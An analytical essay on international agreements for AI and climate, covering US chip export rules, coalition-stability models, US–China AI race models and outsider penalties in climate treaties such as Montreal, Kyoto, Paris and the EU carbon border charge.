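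Opponents argue that rental gives Washington leverage. A data centre owner can cut off access to rented chips in a crisis, which is not possible with chips already inside China, so Washington may be better off if Chinese developers depend on foreign data centres than if they find other supplies. But cutting off access would not disable models that have already been trained. Before November 2026, Washington also had no clear legal way to make an Indonesian company end a lease. Under the new rule it can grant licences and later refuse to renew them, which preserves some of the leverage if BIS approves any applications.

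A related concern is that Chinese developers will buy more Chinese chips, and that Huawei will use the revenue to improve them. If Huawei can already sell every good chip it can get made, extra demand will raise its prices and perhaps its investment, but not its output in the short run. If it has spare capacity, the rule could help it considerably. Supply is probably the tighter limit for now, because of controls on chip-making equipment. Beijing was also encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips well before the rule, so some of the shift would have happened anyway.

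In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed exports to China of chips such as the H200 to be approved case by case. A Chinese company may therefore get a licence to own H200s at home, where Washington has the least control over them, while its use of the same chips in Malaysia also requires a licence. It is hard to defend both policies as ways of preserving leverage, although newer chips such as the B200 still cannot be sold to China.

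Controls could also make Chinese AI development harder to observe. A cloud company knows who its large customers are and roughly how much computing they use, whereas shell companies and smugglers try to hide both. Supporters of the rule can answer that governments saw little of this information before, because data centres had no general duty to collect or report it. The rule should therefore reveal more about companies that comply and less about those that hide. The net effect will depend on how many large renters find it worthwhile to hide, which is difficult to do for long with a cluster of thousands of chips.

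Checking customers may be the most immediate problem. A server maker now has to ask a foreign data centre who its customers are, who owns them and whether they work for a Chinese company. If the data centre won't or can't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. Ansari found that large training customers are relatively easy to identify, which suggests that the first layer of checks is manageable. It is much harder to find out whether a customer's customer is Chinese, and a seller that faces penalties for a wrong answer has a reason to refuse the whole sale. Smaller Chinese companies and data centres in poorer countries would then lose access to chips that the rule lets them use.

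## When does a country gain more from staying in an agreement than from leaving it?

The United States can cut off an Indonesian data centre because the data centre needs American chips. It has much less power over China, which responded to one American rule by restricting rare earths, and no government has that kind of power over the United States. An AI agreement that includes both countries will therefore last only while each prefers staying to leaving. Climate economists have studied this problem for more than thirty years. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) started from the fact that no third party can enforce such treaties, and concluded that they achieve little when many countries share the resource.

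### Why only two or three countries stay

Suppose N identical countries each decide how much effort to put into reducing a shared danger. Each unit of effort by any country brings every country a benefit of b. Supplying q units costs a country (c/2)q², so each further unit costs more than the last.

A country outside the coalition counts only its own benefit. It adds effort until another unit would cost as much as the b it gains, which happens at q = b/c. The members of a coalition of k countries decide together and count the benefit to all k of them, so each supplies kb/c. Total effort is then (b/c)(k² + N − k). Kováč and Schmidt (2019), in *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model*, give the resulting payoffs:

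- A member gets (b²/2c)[k² + 2(N − k)].
- An outsider gets (b²/2c)[2k² + 2(N − k) − 1].

A country that leaves an agreement with k members becomes an outsider facing the remaining k − 1. Putting k − 1 into the outsider's payoff formula and comparing the result with a member's payoff gives the condition for internal stability: k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0, or (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0. This holds only when k is between 1 and 3, so at most three countries stay in the agreement, however many countries there are in the world.

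The table works this out for ten countries with b = 2 and c = 2, so that supplying q units costs q².

| Members | Effort per member | Total effort | Payoff of a member | Payoff if it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 20 | 19 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 23 | 23 |
| 4 | 4 | 22 | 28 | 31 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 163 |

A country that leaves a coalition of three saves 8, because its own cost falls from 9 to 1. Total effort falls from 16 to 12, partly because the two remaining members also do less, so the leaver also loses 8 in benefit. The saving and the loss are equal, which gives the country no reason to prefer leaving or staying. In a coalition of four, leaving saves 15 and loses only 12. The saving grows with the square of the coalition's size while the loss grows only linearly, so the incentive to leave keeps rising as more countries join.

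*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces the two stability conditions to a 1983 study by d'Aspremont and others of price-fixing cartels. Barrett and other economists applied the conditions to environmental treaties in the 1990s and typically found that stable agreements had two or three members. Later work with somewhat different quadratic formulas found at most four.

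The result does not depend on the values of b and c. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, explains that a larger benefit makes members do more, which raises the burden of membership but also raises what a leaver loses when the others cut back. In this model, convincing every government that the danger is twice as great would therefore add no members. The three members would each do more, but the loss from not cooperating would also grow. In the ten-country example, a coalition of three raises the countries' combined payoff from 190 to 286, while full cooperation would raise it to 1,000.

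Actual treaties are often much larger. Nearly every country has joined the Paris Agreement on climate change, for example. One explanation is that large treaties ask for little. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, reports that studies of climate coalitions almost always find them either small or shallow. Grabisch and colleagues also cite a model in which large coalitions form only by including countries that contribute little to the common good. An AI treaty could likewise attract a hundred countries that have no frontier developers and remain stable for years without restraining frontier development.

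### What the others do after one leaves

The small-coalition result assumes that when one country leaves, the others carry on with a slightly weaker agreement. Under this assumption, if all ten countries in the example cooperate, a country gets 100 by staying and 163 by leaving. If its departure ended the agreement altogether, it would get only 19 by leaving, so all ten would stay.

But the other nine would not want to end the agreement. Each would get 83 by carrying on without the leaver and only 19 by ending it, so a threat to end it is hard to believe. Some economists assume the agreement would collapse anyway, and Grabisch and colleagues point out that this assumption accounts for those economists' more hopeful results. Others assume that countries look further ahead and consider whether one departure would lead to more.

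Kováč and Schmidt study a milder response, in which the other countries wait. In the simplest version of their model, each country either acts or does nothing. Acting costs a country 5 and gives every country a benefit of 2. If two countries acted, each would get only 4, less than its cost, so a coalition acts only if it has at least three members. If countries can negotiate only once, the stable coalition has exactly three members, because the agreement fails if any of them stays out.

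If talks can resume in the next period, and countries value a gain in that period at 90% of the same gain today, a coalition of up to twelve countries can form. Suppose one of the twelve stays out. The other eleven could sign at once and get 17 each per period, or wait one period for the missing country and get 19 each per period from then on, which is worth slightly more to them. The missing country knows they will wait, so it gains nothing by holding out.

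This is less encouraging for AI than for climate policy. While governments wait, developers keep training, and a year's delay could use up much of what the agreement was meant to protect. If countries value the next period half as much as this one, the largest possible coalition shrinks from twelve members to four.

Kováč and Schmidt also assume that a signed agreement binds its members, so their model can explain why countries join but not why they comply. As Harstad notes, a country decides once whether to join but decides every day whether to comply, and a country that cheats can expect the others to keep their promises until they notice the cheating. The temptation to cheat therefore depends on how good the monitoring is.

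### Fewer and larger actors

If the world had only two countries, the small-coalition result would not prevent full cooperation, because a coalition of two would include everyone. With the same costs and benefits as in the table, each country would get 4 by cooperating and 3 by leaving, so both would stay.

Concentration also raises the effort countries make without an agreement. In Nordhaus's simple model, a country with a share θ of the world economy suffers the same share of the damage from climate change. It ignores the damage to everyone else, so it cuts its emissions at θ times the rate that would be best for the world. It also produces a share θ of the world's emissions, so it adds θ² times the best rate to the world average cut. Across all countries, these squares sum to the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration, so uncoordinated effort equals the cooperative level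 times this index.

| Division of the world economy | Herfindahl index | Uncoordinated effort as a share of the cooperative level |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal countries | 0.10 | 10% |
| Actual shares of world GDP (Nordhaus) | about 0.12 | about 12% |
| Three countries with 60%, 30% and 10% | 0.46 | 46% |
| Two equal countries | 0.50 | 50% |

The model assumes that countries differ only in size, with the same emissions and damage per dollar of output. The cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the rate at which a country cuts them. Each government decides once, maximises its own country's welfare, and neither rewards nor punishes the others. These are strong assumptions, but Nordhaus's more detailed model with twelve regions gave 11%, close to the simple formula.

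For AI, the assumption most likely to fail is that a country's share of the activity equals its share of the harm. Suppose one country does 80% of frontier development but would suffer only 25% of the harm from a catastrophe, while a second does the other 20% and would suffer 20%. If harm were split in the same proportions as development, their average restraint would be 68% of the cooperative level, which is the Herfindahl index of development. But each country's restraint depends on the harm it expects to suffer itself, so the average, weighted by development, is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 24%. An estimate based on the concentration of AI development in the United States and China therefore overstates how much restraint they would choose on their own.

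*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same gap in a race between two developers. Suppose that deploying a system costs 10 and that the system has a 90% chance of being safe. If it is unsafe, each developer loses 100. A developer that counts only its own losses will deploy once success is worth more than about 22. If it counted both developers' losses, it would wait until success was worth about 33. Even a developer that weighs its own losses correctly will therefore deploy too early.

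Nordhaus also finds that if stable coalitions had two members, the largest country would pair with the second-largest. He suggests that the 2014 climate agreement between the United States and China may have been an example. If ten equal countries formed five pairs, effort would rise only from 10% to 20% of the cooperative level. Two countries that did most of the world's frontier AI development could achieve far more by pairing up.

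### Adding up, weakest link or race

In the pollution model, a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so the benefit depends on the total amount that countries cut. Writers on AI disagree about whether AI safety works this way. Some think safety depends on the least careful actor, and others treat AI as a race in which one country's gain is another's loss.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) applies the additive view, on which countries and companies can free-ride on each other's safety work. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* is an article about a meeting in Venice of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao.

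If the additive view is right, large coalitions will tend to lose members. But a great power may have so much at stake that it provides some safety even if no other country helps, as a large country does in Nordhaus's model. Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately could still provoke each other to race. They also point out that some safety work improves a model's capabilities, which gives a country a reason to keep that work from its rivals.

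The weakest-link view is that the least careful actor determines how safe everyone is. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) applies this view to networks of interacting AI systems, where an attacker may need only one badly secured component, and concludes that compliance by the major actors is not enough. MIRI takes a similar view of superintelligence. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is meant to assure the United States and China that neither country, nor anyone else, is moving towards superintelligence.

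Careful countries have a strong reason to stay when everyone's safety depends on the country that makes the least effort. Suppose each of the ten countries gains 20 for every unit of the lowest effort among them, instead of 2 for every unit of total effort. If all ten supply 10 units, each still gets 100. A country that cuts its effort to 1 now gets 19 instead of 163, because its own safety falls along with everyone else's.

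A country that cares less than the others can lower everyone's effort. If one country gains only 2 for each unit of the lowest effort any country makes, it will supply 1 unit. The other nine then do best to match it, and their payoffs each fall from 100 to 19. A small country can do this as easily as a large one if it has the chips to build something dangerous.

In a race, a country that holds back may also let its rival win. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, opposes a pause by the United States alone, which it says would give China an enormous advantage. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a survey of research on AI safety and ethics, found broad agreement that competition undermines safety precautions. The main disagreement in the papers it covered was over whether developers and states could make cooperation credible and enforceable.

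Restraint can be rational even in a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which the unsafe choice earns more points in every round, whatever the other player does. Two players who are always unsafe also earn more per round than two who are always safe, but their unsafe choices build up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole game, two safe players can expect 59 points each, while two unsafe players can expect 68 points each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. Both players therefore do better by staying safe once the risk exceeds about 13%, although each still has an incentive to choose the unsafe option in every round.

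Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, model two states that each choose to race or to pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and vary how bad the catastrophe would be, how much the winner gains over the loser, how far apart the states are, and how sure they are that superintelligence is possible. Four outcomes can follow:

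- Both states pause because catastrophe would be so costly that racing is not worth it.
- Both race because each fears the other's victory more than it fears catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both would rather pause together than race, but each will pause only if it trusts the other to do so.
- The leader pauses, and the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

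A joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner of the race to superintelligence would gain less, and when it is moderately uncertain whether anyone can build superintelligence at all.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that grows with the gap. The firms can race, or they can pace, which means slowing down to let safety catch up. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, only pacing can last. In between, either can last, and the outcome can depend on what each firm expects the other to do.

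Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If both firms move only as fast as safety advances, their profits grow by 5% a year without the risk of disaster that racing brings. Both are better off with this slower pace if racing would carry a constant disaster risk above about 5% a year. But even above that level, racing can remain an equilibrium, and faster safety research does not rule this out.

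Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms care only about their own lost profits, and point out that pacing would be easier if the firms also counted the harm to society. They find that pacing is harder when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

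Each view fits part of the problem. Safety research adds up if developers share it. A dangerous model with published weights is closer to the weakest-link case, because one developer's decision exposes everyone. Military advantage is a race, and between the United States and China the race probably matters most, since each fears what the other would do with a decisive lead. A small country that hosts data centres cannot win that race, so it is more likely to free-ride or become the weakest link.

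### When the leader would join

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, analyse an agreement that two rival powers would verify with tamper-resistant devices on AI chips. They set the value of the agreement to each side at 1, the value of winning a race at W, and the value of either losing or suffering a catastrophe at 0. A country prefers the agreement if

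W × (chance of avoiding catastrophe) × (chance of winning) < 1.

Suppose that an open race brings a 25% chance of catastrophe, and that the leader would win 80% of the races that end without one. Let the agreement be worth 1 to each country, winning be worth W, and losing or catastrophe be worth 0. Racing is then worth 0.75 × 0.8 × W, or 0.6W, to the leader, so it joins the agreement only if W is below about 1.67. The follower would win the other 20% of races that end without a catastrophe, so racing is worth 0.15W to it, and it joins if W is below about 6.67.

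The table gives the highest value of W at which a country would still join.

| Chance of catastrophe in a race | Leader with an 80% chance of winning | Two equal rivals | Follower with a 20% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.39 | 2.22 | 5.56 |
| 25% | 1.67 | 2.67 | 6.67 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 4.00 | 10.00 |

The leader here would be the United States. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that US models are about seven months ahead of China's. Nobody knows how likely a country with that lead would be to win, so the 80% figure is only an illustration.

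Aarne and Petrie think it reasonable to assume that W is at most 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is at least 10%. At those limits, a country prefers the agreement if its chance of winning a race is below 74%. They add that even a leader with an 80% chance might join, but at W = 1.5 this requires the chance of catastrophe to exceed about 17%. Their conclusion also depends heavily on the value of W, which they chose as a compromise. If states valued extra territory and resources in proportion to the amount, W would be between 2 and 10.

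#### What moves the threshold

Losing to a rival is probably better than a catastrophe that kills everyone, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the leader's threshold would fall from 1.67 to about 1.54 and the follower's from 6.67 to about 4.67. The follower's threshold falls further because the follower is more likely to lose. A worse catastrophe would raise both thresholds. Roussel and colleagues allow the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the value of winning, and if a catastrophe were worth −1, the leader's threshold would rise from 1.67 to about 2.08.

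A leader that is far ahead could also use part of its lead to slow down near the end of the race and do safety work. If this cut its chance of catastrophe from 25% to 10% without reducing its chance of winning, the leader would join an agreement only if W were below 1.39. A large lead can therefore make an agreement less attractive both by making victory more likely and by making the race seem safer.

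Jurisdictional arbitrage also lowers the threshold. The value of 1 assumes that the agreement avoids the major risks. If developers outside it left a 10% chance of catastrophe, the agreement would be worth 0.9 to its members, and the leader's threshold would fall from 1.67 to 1.5. So jurisdictional arbitrage can keep a country from signing even if it expects every other party to comply.

A country's reasons to join can also differ from its reasons to stay. Two equal rivals each have a 50% chance of winning an open race, so with a 25% chance of catastrophe they would both join if W were below 2.67. After joining, one of them might secretly build a head start. If that raised its chance of winning to 80%, it would stay only if W were below 1.67. Equality makes an agreement easier to sign but can make cheating more rewarding, which fits Roussel and colleagues' finding that rivals are most tempted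 to race when they are nearly level. Detecting cheating quickly limits the head start and keeps the cheat's chance of winning closer to 50%.

Roussel and colleagues also suggest that the leader is not always the harder country to persuade. In the outcome where only the leader pauses, the leader can slow down and still expect to win, while the follower has its best chance of winning if it races when the leader does not. Aarne and Petrie instead assume that both sides race if either refuses or breaks the agreement. The leader is therefore likely to be the harder country to persuade if the agreement would end its lead, and the follower is likely to be harder if the agreement would make that lead permanent.

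#### Concessions to the leader

Aarne and Petrie suggest that the follower could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leader. Suppose that W is 2 and the chance of catastrophe is 25%. The leader can expect 1.2 from racing and the follower only 0.3, so an agreement worth 1 to each is not enough for the leader. If the follower gave up 0.4 of its share, the leader would get 1.4 and the follower 0.6, and both would do better than in a race.

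This works because a race destroys value. The agreement is worth 2 to the two countries together, while a race is worth 0.75W. As long as W is below about 2.67, some division of the gains leaves both better off, provided that whatever one country gives up is worth as much to the other. Above that value, any concession large enough to keep the leader in the agreement would leave the follower worse off than a race would.

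A concession that lets the leader keep more chips or better models also leaves it with a good chance of winning if it later quits the agreement. Trade benefits or a larger say in running the agreement would not give it that advantage. The follower may also doubt that the leader will honour its side once it has the concessions, so both would probably want to exchange them in stages.

Research on environmental agreements is mixed on whether payments to countries help. Harstad cites research that found payments could be necessary for a large coalition when countries differ greatly, but also a study in which payments led to more emissions. If a country wins concessions by holding out, others have a reason to hold out too.

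### Fewer signatures, costlier holdouts

Concentration reduces the number of countries that have to sign. MIRI's draft makes the United States and China the first members of the agreement's governing council, and MIRI argues that having few parties would let the council respond faster. Two governments can also watch each other more closely than two hundred can, and neither can assume that its conduct will go unnoticed among that of many others.

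But it also makes each refusal more damaging. The table uses the same costs and benefits as the ten-country example and starts with every country in the agreement.

| Countries in the world | Total effort if all cooperate | Total effort if one leaves | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 82 | 18% |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 44% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 50% |

These figures assume that countries' efforts add up and that a country that leaves still does whatever serves its own interests. In a race, the loss would be greater because the remaining country would have a strong reason to stop restraining itself too. If safety depends on the weakest link, an agreement between the two largest powers would be enough only if they could keep every other country from building dangerous systems, for instance by controlling the supply of chips.

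A country that the others need in the agreement can also demand most of the gains. In the example with W = 2, the follower would accept any share above 0.3, so the leader could ask for almost 1.7 of the 2 available. Such a lopsided agreement would be fragile, because if the follower's chance of winning a race rose from 20% to 30%, racing would be worth 0.45 to it and it would do better to leave.

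## Do penalties on outsiders keep climate and ozone agreements together?

In the basic model of environmental treaties, no more than three countries stay in an agreement, but members can hold a larger group together by penalizing countries that stay out. Three well-known treaties have differed widely in how they treat outsiders.

| Treaty | What members agreed to do | What a country lost by staying out | Who stayed out or left |
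|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Trade in those chemicals with members and, for poorer countries, money to switch | Nobody, in the end |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Industrialised countries accepted binding emission limits | Nothing | The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Set their own targets and report on them | Nothing | The United States, Iran, Libya and Yemen |

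### Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, with a first period running from 2008 to 2012. The United States helped to design it but never ratified it, and faced no penalty. Canada ratified it, but by 2011 its emissions were far above its limit. Canada gave notice of withdrawal that December and left a year later, about two weeks before the first period ended, also without a penalty.

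The Kyoto Protocol penalised members that missed their emissions limits by requiring them to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30%. Canada avoided this penalty by leaving. When a treaty penalises members that fall short but not countries outside it, a struggling member has an extra reason to leave.

Nordhaus tested Kyoto in a computer model of climate coalitions. He started with the countries that originally had binding limits, set the penalty for leaving at zero, and let each region act in its own interest. Every simulation ended with no coalition, and he concludes that Kyoto was doomed from the start. The real treaty did a little better, since 36 countries completed the first period with binding limits. But they produced less than a fifth of the world's emissions, and fewer countries accepted limits for the second period.

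### Montreal

The Montreal Protocol phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators and air conditioners, and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that the protocol also banned members from trading these chemicals, or products that used them, with countries that had not joined. Richer members helped poorer ones pay to switch away from the chemicals and shared technology with them.

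India at first refused to join because it planned to make and use more CFCs. As more countries joined, the trade ban left India with fewer places to sell them, so it had less to gain by staying out. It joined in 1992, after members had also promised to help pay for the switch to substitutes.

The ban became more powerful with each new member. In the ten-country example used earlier, a country gains 63 by leaving an agreement that includes everyone. If all nine remaining members refused to trade with it, and each refusal took away 7, it would gain nothing by leaving. If only four refused, it would lose 28 and could still gain by leaving. A trade ban therefore works best once many countries have joined, and an agreement needs some other way to attract the first ones.

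About two dozen countries initially joined the Montreal Protocol, which later became the first environmental treaty that every country ratified. The trade ban was only one reason. DuPont, the largest American maker of CFCs, no longer earned much from them because its patents had expired, and it had researched replacements it could sell. Jessica Green, a political scientist, argues that corporate power explains more about the failure of climate policy than free-riding does. On that view, Montreal succeeded because the chemical industry supported it.

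Stephen Andersen, who worked on the issue at the US Environmental Protection Agency, instead remembers industry opposing the treaty until governments signed it. He recalls that companies had almost no substitutes to offer at a meeting on alternatives in Montreal, but looked again after the signing and found far more than they had expected. If he is right, the treaty helped create the industry support that later sustained it.

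### Paris

The Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target. Members review each other's progress, but a country that misses its target or leaves faces no sanction. Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested this design in an experiment. Players could avoid a "catastrophe" by putting enough poker chips into a common pot, but they knew only roughly how many would be enough. When players reviewed each other's pledges, they set higher goals and promised more, but they contributed barely more than without the review.

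India's conduct under the Paris Agreement is a useful comparison with 1992. Shortly before signing, India announced plans to double its coal production, and other governments neither threatened it with a penalty nor offered to pay for an alternative. Nathaniel Keohane, who heads an American climate think tank, has defended the agreement, arguing that public targets and reporting need time to work.

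The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. It rejoined in February 2021 after its first withdrawal, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. It gave notice again in January 2025, and its second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), a formal notice to the other parties. A later UN notice, *United States of America* (2026), gives 27 February 2027 as the date the country will also leave the UN climate convention, the Paris Agreement's parent treaty.

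No country except the United States has ever left the Paris Agreement, according to The Independent's *Trump officially pulls US out of landmark Paris climate agreement for second*. The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026) notes that even Argentina, whose president is an ally of Donald Trump, has stayed in. It also cites an estimate that the American withdrawal will add 0.1°C to global warming, when current policies already put the world on course for 2.6°C by 2100.

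The departure of the second-largest emitter therefore did not lead many others to leave. This does not show that a demanding treaty would survive such a loss, because a country that sets its own target gives up little by staying. The agreement has been better at keeping its members than at limiting warming. A UN report in October 2026 found that the outlook for warming was worse than a year earlier and that the United States was a big reason, according to Associated Press' *US is a big reason for the world losing ground in fight* (2026).

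### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus proposed a treaty under which each member would ensure that emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide within its borders costs at least a target price, through a tax or by making companies buy permits. Members would penalize non-members by charging the same percentage tariff on everything they import from them, regardless of how much pollution its production caused.

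He chose a general tariff because a charge on the carbon in traded goods misses most of a country's emissions. American coal-fired power stations, for instance, emit a great deal, but the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity. A general tariff puts all of a country's trade with the club at risk.

His model divides the world into 15 regions and uses trade and emissions data from 2011. Each region decides whether to join by comparing its own costs and benefits. Nordhaus tested target prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a tonne, each with 11 tariff rates from 0% to 10%, for 44 combinations. He set each target price equal to the assumed worldwide damage from one more tonne. He counted a coalition as stable only if no region or group of regions would gain by joining or leaving, and 38 of the 44 combinations were stable.

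| Target price per tonne | Tariff on outsiders | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | None |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | About 2% or more | All |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with members coming and going |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with members coming and going |
| $100 | 10% | Still not all |

Regions with carbon-intensive economies joined least often, because they would have to make the most expensive changes. Across all combinations with a tariff, Canada joined in 88%, the United States in 70%, China in 63% and South Africa in 45%.

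#### Why $25 holds and $100 fails

Nordhaus works through the American decision when the carbon price is $25, the tariff is 4% and the other high-income countries have joined. Joining would cost the United States an extra $11.6 billion a year in emission cuts and save it $3.4 billion in climate damage, a net loss of $8.2 billion. But joining would also spare it $15.6 billion in losses from other countries' tariffs and bring in $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on the remaining outsiders, a total trade benefit of $52.3 billion.

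At $100, members have to cut four times as much as at $25, and the last tonne they cut costs four times as much, so the cuts cost about 16 times as much. The climate benefit to the United States also grows about sixteenfold, but from a much smaller base, and the tariff is worth the same as before. The table scales up Nordhaus's $25 figures in this way, keeping the 4% tariff and the other members fixed. Figures are in billions of dollars a year.

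| Target price | Net climate cost of joining | Trade gain from joining | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 8 | 52 | Gains 44 by joining |
| $50 | 33 | 52 | Gains 19 by joining |
| $100 | 131 | 52 | Loses 79 by joining |

In practice the result at $100 would be even worse, because each country that stays out leaves fewer members to charge the tariff. Nordhaus finds that at medium tariff rates, a club with a target carbon price of $100 achieves a lower worldwide average price than one with a target of $50. A stricter treaty can therefore achieve less restraint than a looser one unless its penalties are also higher.

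### How much activity leaks away?

The leakage rate is the increase in outsiders' emissions divided by the cut in members' emissions. If members cut 100 million tonnes and outsiders then emit 12 million more, the rate is 12% and global emissions still fall by 88 million tonnes.

When some countries cut emissions, emissions elsewhere can rise for three reasons. Factories can move abroad, or lose sales to foreign competitors with lower costs. The countries making cuts also burn less fuel, which makes fuel cheaper for everyone else. Finally, Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, argues that governments may relax their own policies when others cut emissions, because the remaining danger is smaller. In his model, this last effect ranges from nothing, if each extra tonne always does the same harm, to a complete offset of the cuts under other assumptions.

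Most estimates of leakage come from economic models. Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford's 2012 comparison of models of climate policy in industrialised countries found leakage rates between 5% and 19%, with an average of 12%. Charging importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods reduced the average to 8%. Branger and Quirion's 2014 review of 25 studies found averages of 14% without such a charge and 6% with it. Rates in industries such as steel and cement can be much higher than these averages.

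Using data on actual trade, Aichele and Felbermayr (2015) estimated that Kyoto raised the carbon in members' imports from countries without limits by about 8%. That figure measures a change in trade rather than a leakage rate, but it suggests that some leakage occurred even though the treaty was fairly weak.

### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU makes its heavy industry pay for carbon emissions. Since 1 January 2026 it has also charged importers of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. Akin's *USTR Seeks Business Input On The EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2026) explains that importers report the emissions from making the goods and hand over certificates to cover them. Importers can deduct any carbon price the producer has paid at home.

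The price of a certificate follows the price of EU emission permits, according to National Law Review's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). If an importer cannot provide verified emissions figures from the factory, the EU uses default values for the product and country, usually with a mark-up. This gives foreign producers a reason to measure their emissions.

The charge also gives foreign governments a reason to price carbon themselves. Suppose making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the carbon price is €80 per tonne in the EU and €30 in the exporting country. The importer would owe €100 per tonne of steel, before the EU's adjustment for the free permits its own producers receive. If the exporting country raised its price to €80, the total carbon charge on the steel would be the same, but the exporting country's government would collect the €100.

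This charge is much weaker than Nordhaus's penalty because it applies to only a few goods, and a factory with low emissions pays little even if its government has no climate policy. Mavroidis and Tarr, in *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem*, cite modelling that finds such charges too weak to offset all the leakage from EU policy or to make other countries cut their emissions. They want a club with stronger penalties, so they have a reason to favour this conclusion, but it fits Nordhaus's finding about charges on carbon content.

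Companies can also avoid part of the charge without polluting less. Mondaq's *EU’s CBAM Downstream Extension And Anti-Circumvention Amendments* (2026) describes "resource shuffling", in which a producer with several factories sends its cleanest output to Europe and sells the rest elsewhere. Others can turn steel into screws or furniture before exporting it. According to SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension to 417 downstream*, EU negotiators have provisionally agreed to add 417 such products from 2028, which would raise the value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion a year.

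#### How trading partners have responded

Some governments have moved closer to the EU on climate policy. China has expanded its carbon pricing and Turkey has launched a permit-trading scheme, according to Modern Ghana's *EU carbon border tax redraws rules for trade in carbon-heavy goods*. Japan has cited the EU's carbon border charge as a reason for its own climate policies. It is hard to tell how much the charge contributed, since Turkey, for example, had been preparing its scheme for years.

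Britain will introduce its own border charge in January 2027. In November 2026 it agreed with the EU to link their permit markets, and each side plans to exempt the other's goods from its border charge (SteelOrbis, *UK plans CBAM exemptions for EU, EEA and Switzerland from January 2027*, 2026). Iceland and Norway will join the EU charge, also in January 2027 (The Brussels Times, *Iceland, Norway align with EU’s carbon border policy, expanding impact zone*). This looks like the beginning of a club, but its first members already had carbon prices and close ties to the EU.

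The largest economies have been less accommodating. In October 2026 the US Trade Representative asked companies how the charge affected them and what enforcement action might be appropriate. China's commerce ministry began a similar consultation on 1 December, asking whether the charge breaches trade agreements and what China could do about it, according to SteelOrbis' *China launches public consultation on impact of EU CBAM and downstream extension* (2026). Either consultation could be used to prepare retaliation.

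### Would governments really impose the penalties?

A penalty deters only if the members would impose it, and they are unlikely to end the agreement to punish one country. Nordhaus argues that a small tariff avoids this problem. A large economy that taxes imports can push down the prices foreign sellers receive, so the members gain from imposing the penalty. However, his model assumes that outsiders don't respond with tariffs of their own. If they did, members could lose those gains, and the threat would become less credible.

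Retaliation is therefore the more serious problem. Nordhaus would rewrite trade law to ban it, but a powerful outsider could ignore the ban. Mavroidis and Tarr acknowledge that their club may need the United States to join, or at least not to take countermeasures. The rare earths dispute showed how much a large country can achieve by restricting something that others need.

A general tariff on outsiders would probably also breach the current rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which is why Nordhaus wants to amend them. Mavroidis and Tarr reply that the only two amendments ever passed took about 20 years each. They would rely instead on an existing exception for conserving natural resources. The exception requires members to restrict their own producers too, and to accept goods from countries that reach the same goal by other means. They believe a WTO panel would approve their design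 but admit that parts of the law are unsettled.

Existing climate clubs give little reason to expect that penalties on outsiders will hold an agreement together. In *Climate club politics*, Unger reviewed 136 publications and found that no existing club resembles the one Nordhaus proposed or imposes tariffs. Most share knowledge and give technical help. The G7 countries' Climate Club has grown to 46 members. Most members of an alliance against coal power either used no coal when they joined or had nearly finished phasing it out.

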